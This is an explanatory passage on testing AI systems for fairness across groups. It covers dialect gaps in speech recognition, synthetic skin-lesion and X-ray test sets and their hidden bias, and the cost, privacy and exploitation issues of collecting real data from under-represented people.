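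GeoDE's images came from workers for Appen, a crowdwork company. Ramaswamy and colleagues chose countries where Appen already had workers, so most of the African images come from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. They also asked for well-lit pictures in which the object fills at least a quarter of the frame. They received few pictures of stoves until they redefined a stove as any electric, gas or induction cooking surface. That definition excludes stoves that burn wood or charcoal, the fuels used by many of the households that Dollar Street set out to include.

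### Speech across dialects

Speech researchers usually measure errors by the word error rate:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong words} + \text{missing words} + \text{extra words}}{\text{words spoken}}$$

Speakers of African American English often drop the last consonant of a word such as "cold", which then sounds like "coal". If a system writes "coal" instead of "cold" in a ten-word sentence and gets the rest right, its word error rate for that sentence is 10%. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) cites a study in which these dropped consonants were the most frequent source of dialect-related errors.

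In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues published a test of speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, which Herlihy and colleagues later reanalysed. The average word error rate was about 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The recordings of the two groups came from different projects, so part of the gap may reflect how and where the interviews took place. The companies have changed their systems since then, so a buyer today would have to repeat the test on the current versions.

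Recordings from a single region reduce that problem. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) describes a study of four groups in the US Pacific Northwest. Errors were lowest for white speakers, higher for African American speakers, higher still for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and highest for Chicano speakers. The paper also describes a study in which systems did worst on women who spoke minority dialects.

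A test set can include plenty of African American English and still leave out many groups of its speakers. According to *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), early linguists concentrated on working-class Black men in cities, although the dialect varies with gender, region and age. An evaluator who reused recordings drawn mostly from that group would learn little about how well a speech recognition system works for an older woman in rural Georgia.

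### Generating test cases with one attribute changed

Evaluators who cannot find enough real people can try to generate cases with a generator, a model that learns from real pictures or records and then produces new ones to specification. Kabir (2026), in *SCGAN-generated skin-tone-balanced extension of the HAM10000 dataset for fairer dermatological AI*, used a common design in which two networks improve by being trained against each other, one to produce images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. The result was 10,000 small images of skin lesions, half on medium and half on dark skin, with diseases in the same proportions as in HAM10000.

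The attraction for fairness testing is control. An evaluator can ask for the same lesion on light skin and on dark skin, change nothing else, and see whether the classifier changes its answer. No collection of real patients offers such pairs. (Test data joined from separate sources, such as a bank's records and a census, are synthetic too, but they recombine real entries and do not vary one attribute.)

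But on real skin, other features change along with skin tone. Gottfrois and colleagues describe a generated image of a melanoma on very dark skin with easily visible redness and a pale border, a combination they say does not occur in life. A generator might also give a light face the dark marks that acne leaves on dark skin. A classifier's mistakes on such images are not evidence of how it would perform on real patients.

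In *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) compared the true positive rates of three skin-cancer classifiers on generated images and on real images from MILK10K, and found similar patterns. But MILK10K has only six lesions in its darkest skin-tone class, so the comparison can hardly confirm the results for the people who most need a synthetic test.

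*CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) estimated a chest X-ray classifier's ranking score for many small groups of patients, using either generated images or a limited set of real ones. It then compared both sets of estimates with reference estimates.

| Groups | Average error, real images | Average error, generated images |
|---|---|---|
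| Nine rarest (6 to 47 real images each) | 0.074 | 0.023 |
| Nine most common | 0.010 | 0.038 |

Real images win once there are enough of them, because the two methods go wrong in different ways. A small real sample is noisy, and more people reduce the noise. A generator has a fixed bias that more images do not reduce:

$$\text{typical error} = \sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose a model's true positive rate is 80%, and testing on generated images overestimates it by 4 points, no matter how many images are used. A random sample of real patients gives an unbiased estimate, with a typical error of 4 points at 100 patients and less with a larger sample. With fewer than 100 real patients, the synthetic test is the better guide if its bias really is 4 points, but the evaluator needs real patients to measure that bias.

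van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, likewise found that synthetic test sets estimated performance on minority groups better than small real ones, and they ask whether evaluators should move away from limited real data altogether. Other results argue against going that far. In *Downstream Fairness Caveats with Synthetic Healthcare Data* (2022), synthetic health records contained too many people from some groups and too few from others. Some models built on them also showed a bias involving women that did not exist in the real data.

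### Why a generator can miss the same people

A generator learns what a group looks like from the examples it is given. If it was trained on one picture of type VI skin and thousands of type II, its type VI lesions will mostly be type II lesions in a darker colour. Suppose a classifier misses 30% of real cancers on dark skin because many look different from cancers on light skin, but misses only 5% of the recoloured ones. Testing it on ten thousand generated images would give a miss rate of about 5% with a very narrow confidence interval, even though the true rate is 30%.

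General image generators have the same weakness. *GeoDiv* (2026) tested four text-to-image generators and found that none produced images showing a wide range of wealth and poverty. Alluhaibi points to evidence that such systems can show too little dark skin or depict it in ways that are unreliable for diagnosis.

If the generator and the classifier are trained on the same collection of images, the generated images will tend to resemble the classifier's training data, and the test will be too easy. An evaluator can reduce this risk by training the generator on different data, if any exist for the group being tested. Synthetic cases are most useful for finding possible failures, which the evaluator can then check using images of a few dozen real people.

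### Cost, privacy and exploitation

The cost of collecting real cases varies widely. GeoDE's pictures of objects cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in all, while each published picture of a person in FHIBE cost $30. In medicine, the scarce resource may be expertise. Gottfrois and colleagues report that many African countries have fewer than one dermatologist per million people, so building a dataset takes dermatologists' time away from patients.

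Privacy rules can undo some of the gains from recruitment. Google removed faces and tattoos from SCIN's images, deleted pictures that might show children, and searched the web for copies of each photograph. When fewer than ten contributors shared a combination of identifying details, it changed some of those details to "unknown" or merged the people into a larger group. This protects people who would be easy to recognise, but it hides the small intersectional groups that are most important to examine in a fairness test. Older collections often gave people less say, and Wen and colleagues found that only 7 of the 21 open datasets reported consent.

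One objection is that collecting data exploits people in poor countries, who supply it while companies elsewhere sell the product, perhaps at a price those people cannot afford. Releasing the dataset openly does not solve this, because any company can still download it and use it in a product it sells. Members of small groups may also face repeated requests for data, because every developer needs it from them. Improving how well a speech system understands a minority dialect also makes it more effective for eavesdropping on the dialect's speakers.

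Not collecting data also harms the people left out. Wen and colleagues use the term "health data poverty" for people's inability to benefit from an innovation because too little data represents them. Gröger and colleagues note that some writers call the current concentration of skin images in rich countries "data colonialism". PASSION suggests that data can be collected differently. Its patients gave informed consent, African doctors made the diagnoses and helped write the paper, and it covers diseases that local clinics see every day.

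The case against collecting data is stronger for training, where developers want ever larger amounts, than for a test that needs a few hundred people. Test images can stay at the hospital if the developer sends the model and the hospital runs it, returning only the number of patients and errors in each group. The hospital keeps control of the images, but it needs staff and computers that the places with the least data often lack.
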